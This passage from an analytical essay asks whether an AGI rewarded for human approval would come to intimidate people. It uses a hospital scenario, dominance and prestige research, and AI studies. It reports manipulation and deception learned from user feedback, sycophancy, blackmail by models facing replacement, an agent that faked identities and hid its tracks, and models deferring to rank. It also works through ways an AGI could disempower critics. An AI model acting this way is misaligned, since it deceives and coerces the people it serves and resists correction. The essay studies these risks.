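Byrnes would leave out the enemy-side rewards, and the obvious way is to keep the setting positive at all times. This fix seems sound but incomplete. The AGI would never enjoy Ben's fear, and Byrnes argues that it wouldn't need spite to stand up to bullies, since sympathy for their victims and ordinary planning would be enough. But the fix wouldn't change the rewards the AGI gets from Cath and Dan as friends.

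It may also make the AGI worse at reading people. The circuit estimates other people's feelings with predictors that learned from the agent's own, so an AGI that had never felt spite might not recognise it in others. Byrnes suspects that an AGI might need a little spite for this reason, perhaps only during training. Similarly, an AGI that had never been afraid might be easier for Cath to fool.

An agent that sees everyone as a friend is also easier to exploit. *Social drives 1* notes that if you care about someone's wellbeing, they can manipulate you with the emotions they project. For example, a thief could put pressure on the AGI by looking heartbroken when it refused him the key to the drugs cupboard.

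### Five ways to miss disapproval

*Social drives 1* lists five ways a friend's suffering can fail to register, and Byrnes thinks disapproval can fail to register in the same ways. In the hospital, these failures might look like this.

- The AGI pays no attention to the nurse. It sends her complaints to an inbox that it never opens.
- It pays attention, but doesn't react to her as a person. It thinks of her as a staff number with an absence rate.
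- It sees her as an enemy, so her displeasure is pleasant.
- It sees her as unimportant, so her displeasure hardly counts.
- It believes that she is happy when she isn't, as with Cath.

Holding the sign positive deals only with the AGI that sees her as an enemy.

An agent with this drive also has a motive to bring these failures about. Disapproval is unpleasant, and the agent can stop the unpleasantness by behaving better or, more easily, by ceasing to notice the disapproval. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend than that they look away. He suggests that they take pride in being compassionate, that anxiety draws their attention back, and that they have other social drives, such as love and a general urge to think about people. An AGI might have none of these unless somebody built them in. In the *Notes*, Byrnes proposes making it rewarding for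 the AGI to pay attention to people. This would help with the unopened inbox, but the AGI could get that reward by spending its time with cheerful nurses, much as powerful people often surround themselves with flatterers.

Ignoring a complaint makes coercion easier, though it isn't itself coercion. Suppose the AGI wants to cut Ben's pay to balance the budget. His misery would normally count against the plan. But if he can't reach the AGI, or if it has persuaded itself that he doesn't mind, his misery no longer counts and the AGI cuts his pay. False beliefs about the staff also lead to bad plans, so an AGI would probably do better to keep accurate beliefs and avoid situations in which those beliefs hurt.

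The circuit can also make the opposite mistake and react to things that aren't people. Byrnes worries about an AGI that wastes resources on the welfare of teddy bears. For an approval drive, the equivalent would be a screen full of adoring faces, which might take less effort than earning the nurses' respect or frightening them. He thinks people have only a weak tendency to seek out happy things to sympathise with, but an AGI's person detectors would be new, and nobody knows what they would respond to.

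### The drive to feel feared

With the sign positive, the circuit so far doesn't explain why anyone would enjoy having power over people. Byrnes attributes that enjoyment to a separate "drive to feel feared", which he also calls a drive to receive submission. In the parallel circuit he sketches, the brain detects that another person seems to feel fear or submission, scales this by arousal and produces a reward, which is again strongest when the other person is thinking about you. This would lead people to seek dominance for its own sake, as the approval circuit leads them to seek prestige.

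The sketch is even rougher than the rest. The circuit Byrnes describes might reward you for watching a friend submit to a bully who was also threatening you. To fix this, he suggests switching the circuit off whenever you feel fear or submission yourself.

If the hospital's AGI had an approval drive and an equally strong drive to feel feared, it would lose 4 in approval and gain 4 in submission when Ben was visibly afraid. These would cancel out, so any small practical advantage would make frightening him worthwhile. Leaving out the drive to feel feared is clearly better because it restores the full penalty, and nothing in Byrnes's account suggests that an AGI would need that drive to be helpful.

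Fear would still be useful to the AGI. Byrnes's evolutionary explanation for the drive is that an animal gets first access to food and mates without a fight if others submit to it. An agent that can plan could see the equivalent advantage without enjoying anyone's submission. Suppose Ben is about to tell ten colleagues about a mistake the AGI made, which would lower the reward from its next meeting with each of them from 4 to 3. Frightening him into silence would reduce the AGI's reward by 4 but prevent a loss of 10, so the AGI would do it despite disliking his fear, because it wants his colleagues to think well of it.

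### People who no longer matter

Byrnes now thinks that people want approval from those with whom the stakes feel high, whether or not they admire them. He used to think people wanted it from those they like or admire. His nine-year-old son craved his parents' admiration, but hardly cared that a four-year-old idolised him. The stakes feel higher when the other person has the power to affect your life. Byrnes suspects that people even react innately to height, because a tall person could beat them up.

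If the AGI's circuit worked this way, the AGI would care less about the nurses' feelings as it gained control over them. Say a nurse's importance drops from 5 to 0.5 once she can no longer do anything that affects the AGI. Even convincing flattery from her then adds only 0.4 to the AGI's reward. This is somewhat reassuring, since the AGI would gain little by subduing people for their applause. Hegel's master has a similar problem, because he gets recognition only from someone he has subordinated. But the nurse's misery also subtracts only 0.4, so the drive restrains the AGI less as its power to hurt her grows.

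The change in importance also gives the AGI a reason to disempower its critics. Suppose a nurse called Eve openly dislikes the AGI, which lowers its reward by 4 at every meeting. If the AGI takes away her power to affect it, the loss falls to 0.4, a gain of 3.6. If it then frightens her into smiling convincingly, it gains another 0.8. More than four-fifths of the total gain comes from making her powerless, and the AGI gets that part even if she goes on hating it openly. Taking away Ann's power would shrink the AGI's reward from 4 to 0.4, so it would prefer to leave its admirers independent.

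Programmers could avoid this by setting each person's importance themselves. Byrnes says in the *Notes* that they could use video classifiers to choose whose approval the AGI wants, whereas human parents can't choose whom their teenagers admire. If they fixed every nurse's importance at 5, the AGI would still lose 4 from Eve's dislike however powerless she became, so it would gain nothing by merely disempowering her. But a convincing smile from her would also be worth 4, so frightening her into one would now gain the AGI 8 instead of 0.8. Much more would therefore depend on whether the AGI could recognise a frightened smile.

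## What happens to prestige-seeking people as their power grows

People are the best available example of agents that want admiration, and some have held enormous power over others. An ideal experiment would give admiration-seeking people control over others' pay or safety and test whether they started making threats. Much of the research on dominance and prestige addresses this question only indirectly, because it measures what group members think of someone rather than what that person wants.

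### Getting ahead in student groups

In *Two Ways to the Top*, Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013) put 191 students at the University of British Columbia into 36 single-sex groups of strangers. Each student privately ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the moon. Each group then had 20 minutes to agree on a ranking, and its members would each get $5 if their ranking scored well. Afterwards the students rated one another on dominance, with statements such as "I am afraid of him/her", and on prestige, with statements such as "I respect and admire him/her". To measure each student's influence, the researchers compared the group's ranking with the student's private one.

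The table gives correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| Measure | Dominance | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Influence, as group members saw it | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Influence on the group's actual ranking | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| How much group members liked the person | −0.06 | 0.73 |
| Success at making friends, as outside observers saw it | −0.18 | 0.38 |

So frightening people worked about as well as earning their respect, but neither worked very well. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the differences in actual influence. The average dominance score was also 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, so the more dominant people in these groups were probably pushy more often than frightening.

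The figures for liking cast doubt on the idea that an approval drive would restrain a bully. Zeng and colleagues report that in this study dominant women were somewhat less popular with the other women (a correlation of −0.24), but dominant men were about as popular as other men (0.08). An agent in one of the men's groups that cared only about being liked would have had little reason to stop pushing people around. More serious threats would presumably have hurt its popularity more.

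Cheng and colleagues treat dominance and prestige as strategies that anybody can use, rather than as types of person. Across the students the two scores were uncorrelated (0.01), so how much people admired someone didn't predict how much they feared that person. The same paper cites research by Griskevicius and colleagues (2009), in which 48% of men and 45% of women gave concerns about status and reputation as the main reason for their last aggressive act. Inducing a desire for status also made both sexes more inclined to be aggressive. This is some evidence that wanting status can make people aggressive, but wanting status can include wanting to be feared, so it doesn't establish that wanting to be admired would have the same effect.

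### What students did after they gained rank

Redhead, Cheng and colleagues, in *On the dynamics of social hierarchy*, followed 263 students in 66 groups through a 16-week course project worth 30% of their grade. The students rated their teammates in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 16. In week 2, both prestige and dominance were associated with higher rank (partial correlations of 0.32 and 0.20). After that, prestige continued to raise rank, with an estimated effect of 0.33 and a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) of 0.05 to 0.66. The interval for dominance was −0.09 to 0.38, so dominance may have had no effect.

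The most relevant result is that students gained prestige after they rose in rank (an effect of 1.10, with an interval of 0.66 to 1.58) but did not clearly become more dominant (the interval was −0.11 to 0.47). The data are still consistent with a moderate increase in dominance, which was the noisiest of the three measures.

This is mildly reassuring, but "rank" here meant that teammates paid attention to someone and saw them as leading. The groups had no formal positions of power, so the study couldn't test what people do once they can punish their critics.

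Redhead and colleagues attribute the rise in prestige to people's tendency to admire whoever others already defer to. An admiration-seeking AGI could exploit this tendency by acquiring influence first and gaining admiration as a result. At the hospital, it might ask to control the budget partly because people look up to whoever does. The researchers caution that observational data can't settle whether rank or something closely related to it caused the later prestige.

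Psychologists also disagree about whether intimidation stops working over time. Redhead and colleagues concluded that only prestige maintains rank, whereas McClanahan, Maner and Cheng, in a later study that Zeng and colleagues cite, concluded that both prestige and intimidation do. Durkee and colleagues (2020) surveyed people in a range of large societies and found that being able and willing to harm others added little or nothing to status, once they accounted for being able and willing to benefit others. Zeng and colleagues reply that the survey's description of "social influence" brought prestige to mind, and that some translations used a word for prestige itself. A reanalysis found that dominance did matter, though less than prestige. Cheng is an author of the moon-landing study, the semester study, McClanahan's study and the review, so these four sources are not independent.

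None of these ratings measures motives. The students whom everybody admires may not be the ones who want admiration. Research on tactics comes a little closer to measuring motives. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Ketterman and Maner in which dominance was associated with both coercing people and pleasing them, while prestige was associated only with pleasing them. This is somewhat reassuring about an approval drive, but pleasing people can also make threats possible later, because someone who provides benefits can threaten to withhold them. For example, an AGI that has always granted nurses the leave they wanted could threaten to refuse it.

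### How admired people acquire the power to punish

Admired people often end up able to punish others, whether or not they set out to. According to Zeng and colleagues, people form coalitions around someone they admire, and the leader can then use the group's combined strength against disloyal followers and outsiders.

An admired AGI seems more likely to come to coerce people through its admirers than by suddenly deciding to make threats. Suppose most nurses at a hospital admire its AGI, and one of them, Ben, complains about it. His colleagues think he is being unfair to an AGI that has treated them well, so they stop talking to him and refuse to swap shifts. Ben stops complaining. The AGI benefits from his silence without having threatened anyone, and it needn't enjoy his fear. If it then noticed that critics went quiet wherever its admirers were loyal, it would have a reason to encourage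 such loyalty. Ben's misery would count against doing so, but the approval of thirty colleagues could easily outweigh it.

Admiration can also lead to wealth and office, and an office usually brings control over rewards and punishments. Zeng and colleagues suggest that such authorities may behave like admired experts most of the time and use coercion only on limited occasions. In many societies, people both respect and fear their shamans. Hawley found that the children and adolescents who combined helpfulness with aggression were the most successful at controlling resources, partly because their helpfulness reduced the social penalty for aggression. An AGI in charge of the rota could behave pleasantly for years and still treat the occasional serious critic harshly. Cheng and colleagues, however, studied groups that met for 20 minutes and found that the effects of dominance and prestige added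 together, with no extra benefit from combining them.

Power may also make people less responsive to disapproval. According to Zeng and colleagues, low rank in a dominance hierarchy makes people more sensitive to social threats and more inhibited, while high rank has the opposite effect. This fits Byrnes's suggestion that people care less about the approval of those who can't affect them. But the finding concerns people who hold rank through dominance, so it may not apply to leaders who gained their rank through admiration and still depend on it.

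### What holds human bullies back

Zeng and colleagues discuss how norms, the freedom to leave, coalitions and weapons make it hard to dominate a human group. Their examples come mainly from mobile hunter-gatherers, whose social life probably resembles the conditions in which human status psychology evolved.

Hunter-gatherer communities punish bullies by escalating from criticism and ridicule to ostracism and, in extreme cases, execution. They also watch for early signs of bullying, such as giving orders or sharing food selfishly. Criticism and ridicule would bother an AGI with an approval drive, however powerful the AGI became, as long as it paid attention to them. Ostracism and execution would work only if people could exclude the AGI or switch it off, and an AGI far more powerful than them could prevent both. Norms can also push bullies towards subtler methods. Zeng and colleagues think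 human dominance had to become less obvious to adapt to rules and onlookers. Similarly, an AGI that assigned shifts and wanted to punish a worker without annoying anyone else could give him a run of bad ones, each with a plausible excuse.

People can also walk away from a bully. Marriage between bands, gift exchange and shared rituals gave hunter-gatherers friends and relatives elsewhere. In the evolutionary models that Zeng and colleagues review, a dominant individual can impose less inequality when subordinates have good alternatives, and when the dominant benefits more from their presence. A nurse can resign from one hospital, but resigning wouldn't help her if copies of the same AGI ran every hospital in the country. Her departure also restrains the AGI only if it wants her to stay. An AGI with an approval drive might want to keep her as an admirer, but this would also give it a reason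 to stop her from leaving.

The models also suggest that an approval drive could give people what biologists call leverage, which subordinates have when they provide something that nobody can force out of them. A far stronger AGI could probably replace the nurses with machines, so they would gain nothing by threatening to strike. But it couldn't get sincere admiration by threatening them. If designers managed to make an AGI want sincere admiration, people would therefore have leverage that they wouldn't lose merely because the AGI became stronger. They would lose it if the AGI was satisfied with a show of admiration, or if it learned to produce sincere admiration by manipulation.

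Coalitions are probably the most important check on a human bully, because even the strongest person is weaker than several others acting together. They also make people braver. Redhead and colleagues cite research in which people who had companions judged an opponent to be smaller and less muscular. This confidence is often justified against another person, but it would just get more people hurt against an AGI stronger than the hospital staff combined. Coalitions also need private conversation, which would be hard to arrange if the AGI could read everyone's messages.

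Poisoned arrows and ambush tactics made it much less risky for weak people to kill a strong one, and language let them plan it together. Such attacks work on people because even the most feared man has to sleep. An AGI that runs on one computer with an accessible power switch is vulnerable in much the same way, but one with copies in many places is not, and it could have weapons of its own.

People's ability to leave, form coalitions or use weapons would therefore do little to restrain a far stronger AGI, and norms would restrain it only through its own dislike of criticism. The students in the semester study faced ordinary human checks, since they could gossip about a domineering teammate or side with one another. They didn't become bullies, but we can infer little from that about what they would have done without those checks.

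### Why the powerful attract flatterers

Powerful people tend to have flatterers around them, and Byrnes gives two explanations that don't require fear. First, powerful people can choose their company, and because they enjoy praise, they choose people who praise them. Second, their subordinates also have approval drives, and people especially want the approval of someone important, so a subordinate who started out independent can become a flatterer. Byrnes considers himself unusually frank, but says that the few times he has talked to famous people he admires, he has felt a strong pull to please and impress them right away.

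Both could happen around an AGI. Suppose 5 of the hospital's 50 nurses openly dislike it. If it meets everyone equally often, one meeting in ten is unpleasant. If it meets its critics a tenth as often as the others, the share falls to about one in ninety, although nobody's opinion has changed. Nurses who admire the AGI may also start telling it what they think it wants to hear. Probably the AGI would flatter others at first, while the hospital's managers could still replace it, and others would start to flatter it as it gained power over them.

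Flattery probably does more harm than good. It could make coercion less likely, since an AGI that already gets plenty of praise has less to gain by frightening people. But the AGI would also hear about fewer of its mistakes, and its few remaining critics would look like troublemakers, so everyone else would more readily approve of punishing them. Outsiders would also find coercion harder to detect, because an inspector who found the whole staff praising the AGI couldn't tell whether they were sincere, ambitious or frightened.

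### From people to an AGI

The students in these experiments had very little power over one another, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of good behaviour with real power. Redhead and colleagues list situations in which dominance might work for longer, including dealings between two people, large and fragmented groups, and formal authority. A hospital AGI could easily have all of these advantages, because it would deal with nurses one at a time, across many shifts, with official control over their hours. Redhead and colleagues also suggest that dominant people may ostracise competitors (citing Case and Maner's 2014 work on leaders who undermine their own groups) and may change a group's structure to disable its defences. An AGI could change the structure by making sure that its critics never worked the same shift.

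History includes much larger power gaps, and many rulers terrorised their subjects, but this record probably exaggerates how often an ordinary admiration-seeker would become a tyrant. Many rulers had fought for their positions, and people who wanted only to be liked may have lost early or never tried. Rulers also had rivals who might kill them, so they had reasons to frighten people that had nothing to do with approval.

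It is not clear that ruthless people rise more easily. Zeng and colleagues cite a 14-year study by Anderson and colleagues in which dominant and aggressive behaviour helped people gain power in companies. But according to the study's title, selfish, combative and manipulative people "do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work".

People who inherited their power might be a fairer sample. Cheng and colleagues use the example of Henry Ford II, a very successful businessman and a grandson of the car company's founder, who humiliated and punished his employees and told those who contradicted him, "My name is on the building." But he is one man, and we can't tell from his outbursts whether he wanted his employees to admire him or simply to obey.

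The same difficulty affects nearly all the human evidence. If Byrnes is right that people have a drive to feel feared as well as a drive for approval, then an admired leader who bullies people may be enjoying their fear, and an AGI without that drive would have one less reason to do the same. But human leaders usually have some sympathy for the people they lead, and an AGI might not. The most relevant human cases for an approval drive are those in which someone frightened some people to keep everyone else's admiration, as the AGI might do when Ben knows about its mistake. We can't distinguish these cases from bullying for pleasure using ratings of who frightens whom.

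## What trained AI systems have done to win approval or compliance

Experiments on AI systems could avoid the main weakness of the human evidence, which is that we seldom know what an admired bully wanted. Researchers can choose exactly what to reward an AI system for, but they can't give a person a wish for admiration and remove every other motive. So far, the experiments have avoided this weakness only partly. In one group of experiments, chatbots were rewarded for approval alone but had no power over anybody. Other systems have dominated or blackmailed, but they did so to win a game, finish a task or stay switched on.

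### Manipulation learned from approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots to get thumbs-up ratings from users simulated by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. A reinforcement learning algorithm updated the chatbot based on the ratings, and the researchers repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

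"On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback" describes chatbots trained on simulated users' feedback in four settings where the researchers expected trouble. In one, the chatbot acted as a therapist and learned to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, because they liked being encouraged. In another, it tried to book travel with a tool that failed without users seeing the failure. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. When users were undecided about something like smoking for the first time, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, because those who went ahead enjoyed themselves and gave higher ratings. On politics, it learned to agree with even the most extreme users.

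All this took only a few rounds of training, even though the algorithm explored only by random variation and the original model had behaved almost entirely properly. So trial-and-error learners can't be relied on to miss a harmful strategy. But manipulation may be unusually easy to find this way. If a slightly too encouraging reply gets a few more thumbs up, the next version of the chatbot will be more encouraging still. A slightly threatening reply would probably just annoy the user, so small improvements wouldn't lead the algorithm towards intimidation.

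The most worrying result came from the therapy setting, where the researchers made most users independent-minded, so that they no longer rewarded bad advice, and left a minority who were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to recognise this minority from their background information and to manipulate only them, even when they made up just 2% of users. It treated everyone else properly. An AGI that learned to do the same at the hospital might pick out the one nurse in fifty who was easy to manipulate, and a survey of average staff satisfaction would not reveal it.

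The remedies had limited success. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the total, though it improved the chatbot's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the travel-booking setting, the filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of travelling instead, which was harder to detect.

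When Williams and colleagues also let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. The written reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply, but the result suggests that someone searching an AGI's reasoning for malice might find only concern for the staff.

None of these experiments involved real users, and the researchers call the setting with the undecided users unrealistic. They got similar results with other small models of the time. Wen and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in experiments with human raters.

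The behaviours the researchers list include manipulation, deception and extreme sycophancy, but not threats. This is only weak evidence that training for approval doesn't teach intimidation, because the chatbot had almost nothing to threaten users with, and they lost nothing by giving a thumbs down. In the therapy setting, each conversation was one reply followed by a rating, so the chatbot never dealt with the same critical user again. The researchers also tried training over as many as ten exchanges, where a threat might have had time to work, but the training was too unstable to produce much more harm than the short conversations had.

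Something similar happened with a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It had first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum.

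OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. The small number of users who tried the update liked it, as you would expect if the problem was that the model had become too eager to please. A few expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

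The case is at best suggestive evidence about approval rewards, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and gave no figures for how much each change contributed. The case is still relevant to Byrnes's hope of balancing an approval drive against other motives. OpenAI had such a balance and upset it with a change that had looked beneficial on its own.

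### Dominance without a reward for status

*Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024) showed that agents can form a pecking order even when they aren't rewarded for rank. Small neural networks played Chicken, a game in which two players each pick "hawk" or "dove". When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 5 and the dove loses 2. Two doves get nothing, and two hawks lose 10 each. The agents played in groups of six, paired at random each round, and each knew only who its opponent was.

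If an opponent plays hawk with probability q, then on average

dove gets −2q

hawk gets 5(1 − q) − 10q = 5 − 15q

so hawk is the better choice when q is below 5/13, or about 38%. Suppose one agent happens to be slightly timid. Its partner does better by playing hawk more often against it, which makes timidity the better choice for the first agent, and before long one of them always gives way.

The researchers trained 300 groups, which settled into 248 different hierarchies. Only 17 of these contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. In the rest, the agents ranked in a straight line from top to bottom. Dominance among six agents can be arranged in 32,768 ways, of which only 720 are straight lines, so the result is very unlikely to be chance. An agent that had learned to be bold against one opponent was probably bolder against the others too. The researchers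 also gradually hid the opponents' identities, and found that the hierarchies depended on the agents being able to tell one another apart.

This is roughly the kind of dominance at issue here, since the loser yields because not yielding would be worse. But the game more or less guarantees it. Agents can't earn deference by being useful, so the experiment can't show whether they would prefer dominance to prestige. Rachum and colleagues also think dominance hierarchies may be useful, because they prevent damaging fights. In this game a hawk and a dove get 3 between them, more than two doves get.

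The hawk in this game also suffers badly if its opponent fights back, but a hospital's AGI might not. Suppose the AGI loses only 1 in a clash, while the nurse still loses 10. Playing hawk is then the AGI's better choice whatever the nurse does, and her best reply is always to give way. This would happen even if nobody rewarded the AGI for status, approval or being feared.

### Threats for other purposes

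Language models have threatened people in tests, though not in order to be liked. In June 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* described experiments on 16 models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude models. Each model acted as an email agent at a fictional company and learned from the emails that an executive called Kyle was about to have it replaced and was having an affair. In the main version, it also had instructions to serve American interests, which the company was about to stop putting first. The researchers counted how often each model tried to blackmail Kyle in 100 runs.

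| Model | Replacement and a conflict of goals | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |

When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. So having compromising information about Kyle wasn't enough, and the models also needed a reason to use it.

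These percentages don't measure how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use. The researchers wrote the story so that only blackmail seemed likely to work, and revised it until two of the Claude models misbehaved more often. Still, telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage lowered its blackmail rate only from 96% to 37%. When the researchers asked it to consider whether it was being tested, it blackmailed Kyle in 55% of the runs in which it described the situation as real and in 6.5% of those in which it described it as a test.

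In an earlier demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 hinted at what it knew without making an explicit threat. An AGI could do the same to a nurse, and anyone reading its messages might think the conversation was merely awkward.

The blackmail required only Kyle's compliance, so it would have worked even if he cancelled the replacement while hating the model. An agent that wanted his good opinion would have had much less to gain from blackmail. The experiment therefore supports the prediction that an agent rewarded for deference would use threats, but it provides little evidence about an agent rewarded for sincere admiration.

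The models may also have learned blackmail from something other than their rewards. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally encouraged it. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. When Claude 4 was put in charge of an email account, it relied on what it had learned from text before that training, probably including science fiction about dangerous AIs. As evidence, they found that training a model on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut blackmail from 65% to 19%.

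If they are right, the blackmail is weak evidence of what a model would learn from an approval reward, but it does show that a model can resort to coercion without having practiced it.

Anthropic has since largely dealt with this behaviour. The company says every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the test (The Next Web, 2026), though a zero may partly reflect familiarity with such tests. Kutasov and colleagues say that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored almost zero after training on similar scenarios, but still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike its training scenarios.

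*Incident Report*, published in August 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, later described a case that involved real people. An agent working on a cybersecurity exercise tried to get malicious code into a public software project. A volunteer maintainer had to approve the code first, so the agent created several fake identities and used them to pressure him. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

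This came from a set of 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution, but others misbehaved even with the right instructions. AISI doesn't know how far the agent understood that its targets were real.

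The agent sought the maintainer's approval only in the sense of permission, and only because it needed that permission to complete the task. Inventing supporters was closer to manipulation than to a threat. It would also be a good way to seek prestige, since people tend to admire whoever others already admire. An AGI that invented satisfied colleagues might raise a nurse's opinion of it without helping or frightening her.

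Another maintainer had already faced something more like punishment. Willison (2026) reports that Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the charting library matplotlib, turned down a code change from an account apparently run by an AI agent. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice. Actuarial Review's *The STEM hero at the front lines of the AI revolution* says he was applying a policy that required human contributors.

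Several sources confirm the attack, but none confirms that the agent decided on it alone. The AI Incident Database dates it to 11 February 2026 and lists both the agent's operator and its language model as unknown. A reader of *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026), a post by the security writer Bruce Schneier, objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. If the operator had told it to fight back against refusals, this is an ordinary case of a person using a tool to harass someone. If not, it comes closest of the cases here to an agent punishing a person for withholding approval, though we still wouldn't know whether the agent was trying to change his mind.

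### When the approver is another model

Collecting human ratings is slow and expensive, so developers often use language models to supply feedback. They could also use a model in an approval drive, to estimate what people would think of the AGI. Two studies from 2026 suggest that models defer to rank even when nobody threatens them, so having no salary to lose may not protect such a model from intimidation.

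Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, gave pairs of agents unequal roles, such as school principal and teacher, and had them talk. Sometimes one agent tried to change the other's mind or made a request that a model should refuse, which could be as mild as asking for a dirty joke. Another model judged the results. The table covers four of the six models tested.

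| Model | Persuaded by a junior partner | Persuaded by a senior partner | Complied with a junior partner | Complied with a senior partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |

The differences are all in the same direction, but they are small, and human checkers agreed with the judge only about 80% of the time. The paper also gives a second figure, 6.9%, for Llama's compliance with a senior partner, so I wouldn't put much weight on any single number.

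An agent that maximises reward would still exploit a small difference if claiming seniority carried no penalty. Instructions can reduce the effect. When the researchers told GPT-5 to show no bias towards authority, senior partners persuaded it in only 1.8% of conversations and junior ones in 1.6%. But it had become almost impossible to persuade at all, so it would be of little use as an approver that is supposed to recognise good work.

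In Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Vijjini said that the models copy the dynamics of real human conversations. The experiments fit this explanation, since an extra stage of training on preferences made little difference to the effects. If Vijjini is right, a model standing in for the nurses may reproduce their deference along with their opinions.

Barkett's master's thesis, *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), found a larger effect on a simpler task. Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, rated the sentiment of film reviews, saw each other's ratings and could then revise their own. When one copy was labelled a senior expert and the other a junior trainee, the junior moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials and the senior in 24%.

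That isn't necessarily a fault, because deferring to an expert is often sensible. The titles combined expertise with authority, so the result could reflect prestige, dominance or both. Barkett also paired the model with an older and weaker one, GPT-3.5-turbo, which deferred in 78% of trials whichever model was senior. He concludes that capability matters more than status. If he is right, this would be a serious problem for any plan to have weak models supervise a stronger AGI. But he tested only one such pair, and GPT-3.5-turbo may simply change its mind easily. Also, when the weaker model was senior, the stronger one deferred about as often as the weaker one did.

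Neither study attached consequences to disagreement, so neither tested how a model approver would respond to a threat. An AGI that ran the hospital's computers could threaten to replace the approver, and the blackmail experiments suggest that some models act as though replacement matters to them. Williams and colleagues point out that a chatbot usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge it, and so can't exploit that person's weaknesses. But if a single model judged everything, the AGI could practise on it thousands of times and find out what worked.

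### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested whether a system rewarded only for people's approval would begin to intimidate them if it had power over them. Researchers could test this in a simulation of the hospital rota.

Language models would play 50 nurses, each of whom would rate the agent after every shift, and those ratings would be the agent's only reward. Its instructions would mention no other goal and no plan to replace it, since either could lead it to make threats for reasons other than wanting good ratings. Some copies of the agent would only draft rotas for a manager to approve, while others would also handle complaints or set pay.

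Each week, the experimenters would choose a few nurses at random and have them give the agent a low rating, however good the rota was. They would then compare the next week's shifts:

C = (share of critics given a bad shift) − (share of other nurses given a bad shift)

If 30% of the critics and 10% of the others got bad shifts, C would be 0.2. Because the critics were chosen at random, the agent's response to the criticism would be the only likely explanation for a large difference.

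A positive C wouldn't prove intimidation, because the agent could have learned to give its limited supply of good shifts to the nurses who thanked it most. To separate the two explanations, the test would include some critics who were about to retire and would never rate the agent again. An agent that only rewarded gratitude would have no reason to treat a retiring critic differently when others were watching, while one that used her as a warning would give her bad shifts more often when her colleagues could see it and knew why.

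The experiment would need a comparison group of agents with the same powers but rewarded for covering the wards properly, to show how much of the punishment came from the approval reward. It would also need a group with no further training, in case the model had already learned from stories to threaten people. Training a small network from scratch would also help, because its training would include no stories.

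The hardest part would be making the simulated nurses realistic. If the programmers wrote nurses who gave higher ratings when frightened, the agent would learn to frighten them, but the experimenters would learn nothing about people. They would first have to measure how real volunteers rate someone who controls a small part of their pay, both anonymously and by name, and then check that the simulated nurses behaved the same way.

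A negative result could mean that the agent never discovered intimidation. The experimenters could test this by showing some agents a few examples of threats that raised their ratings and a few of threats that lowered them. If these agents kept threatening people, the reward could sustain coercion even if ordinary training rarely led to it. If they stopped, the reward would have discouraged coercion, at least at that level of power.

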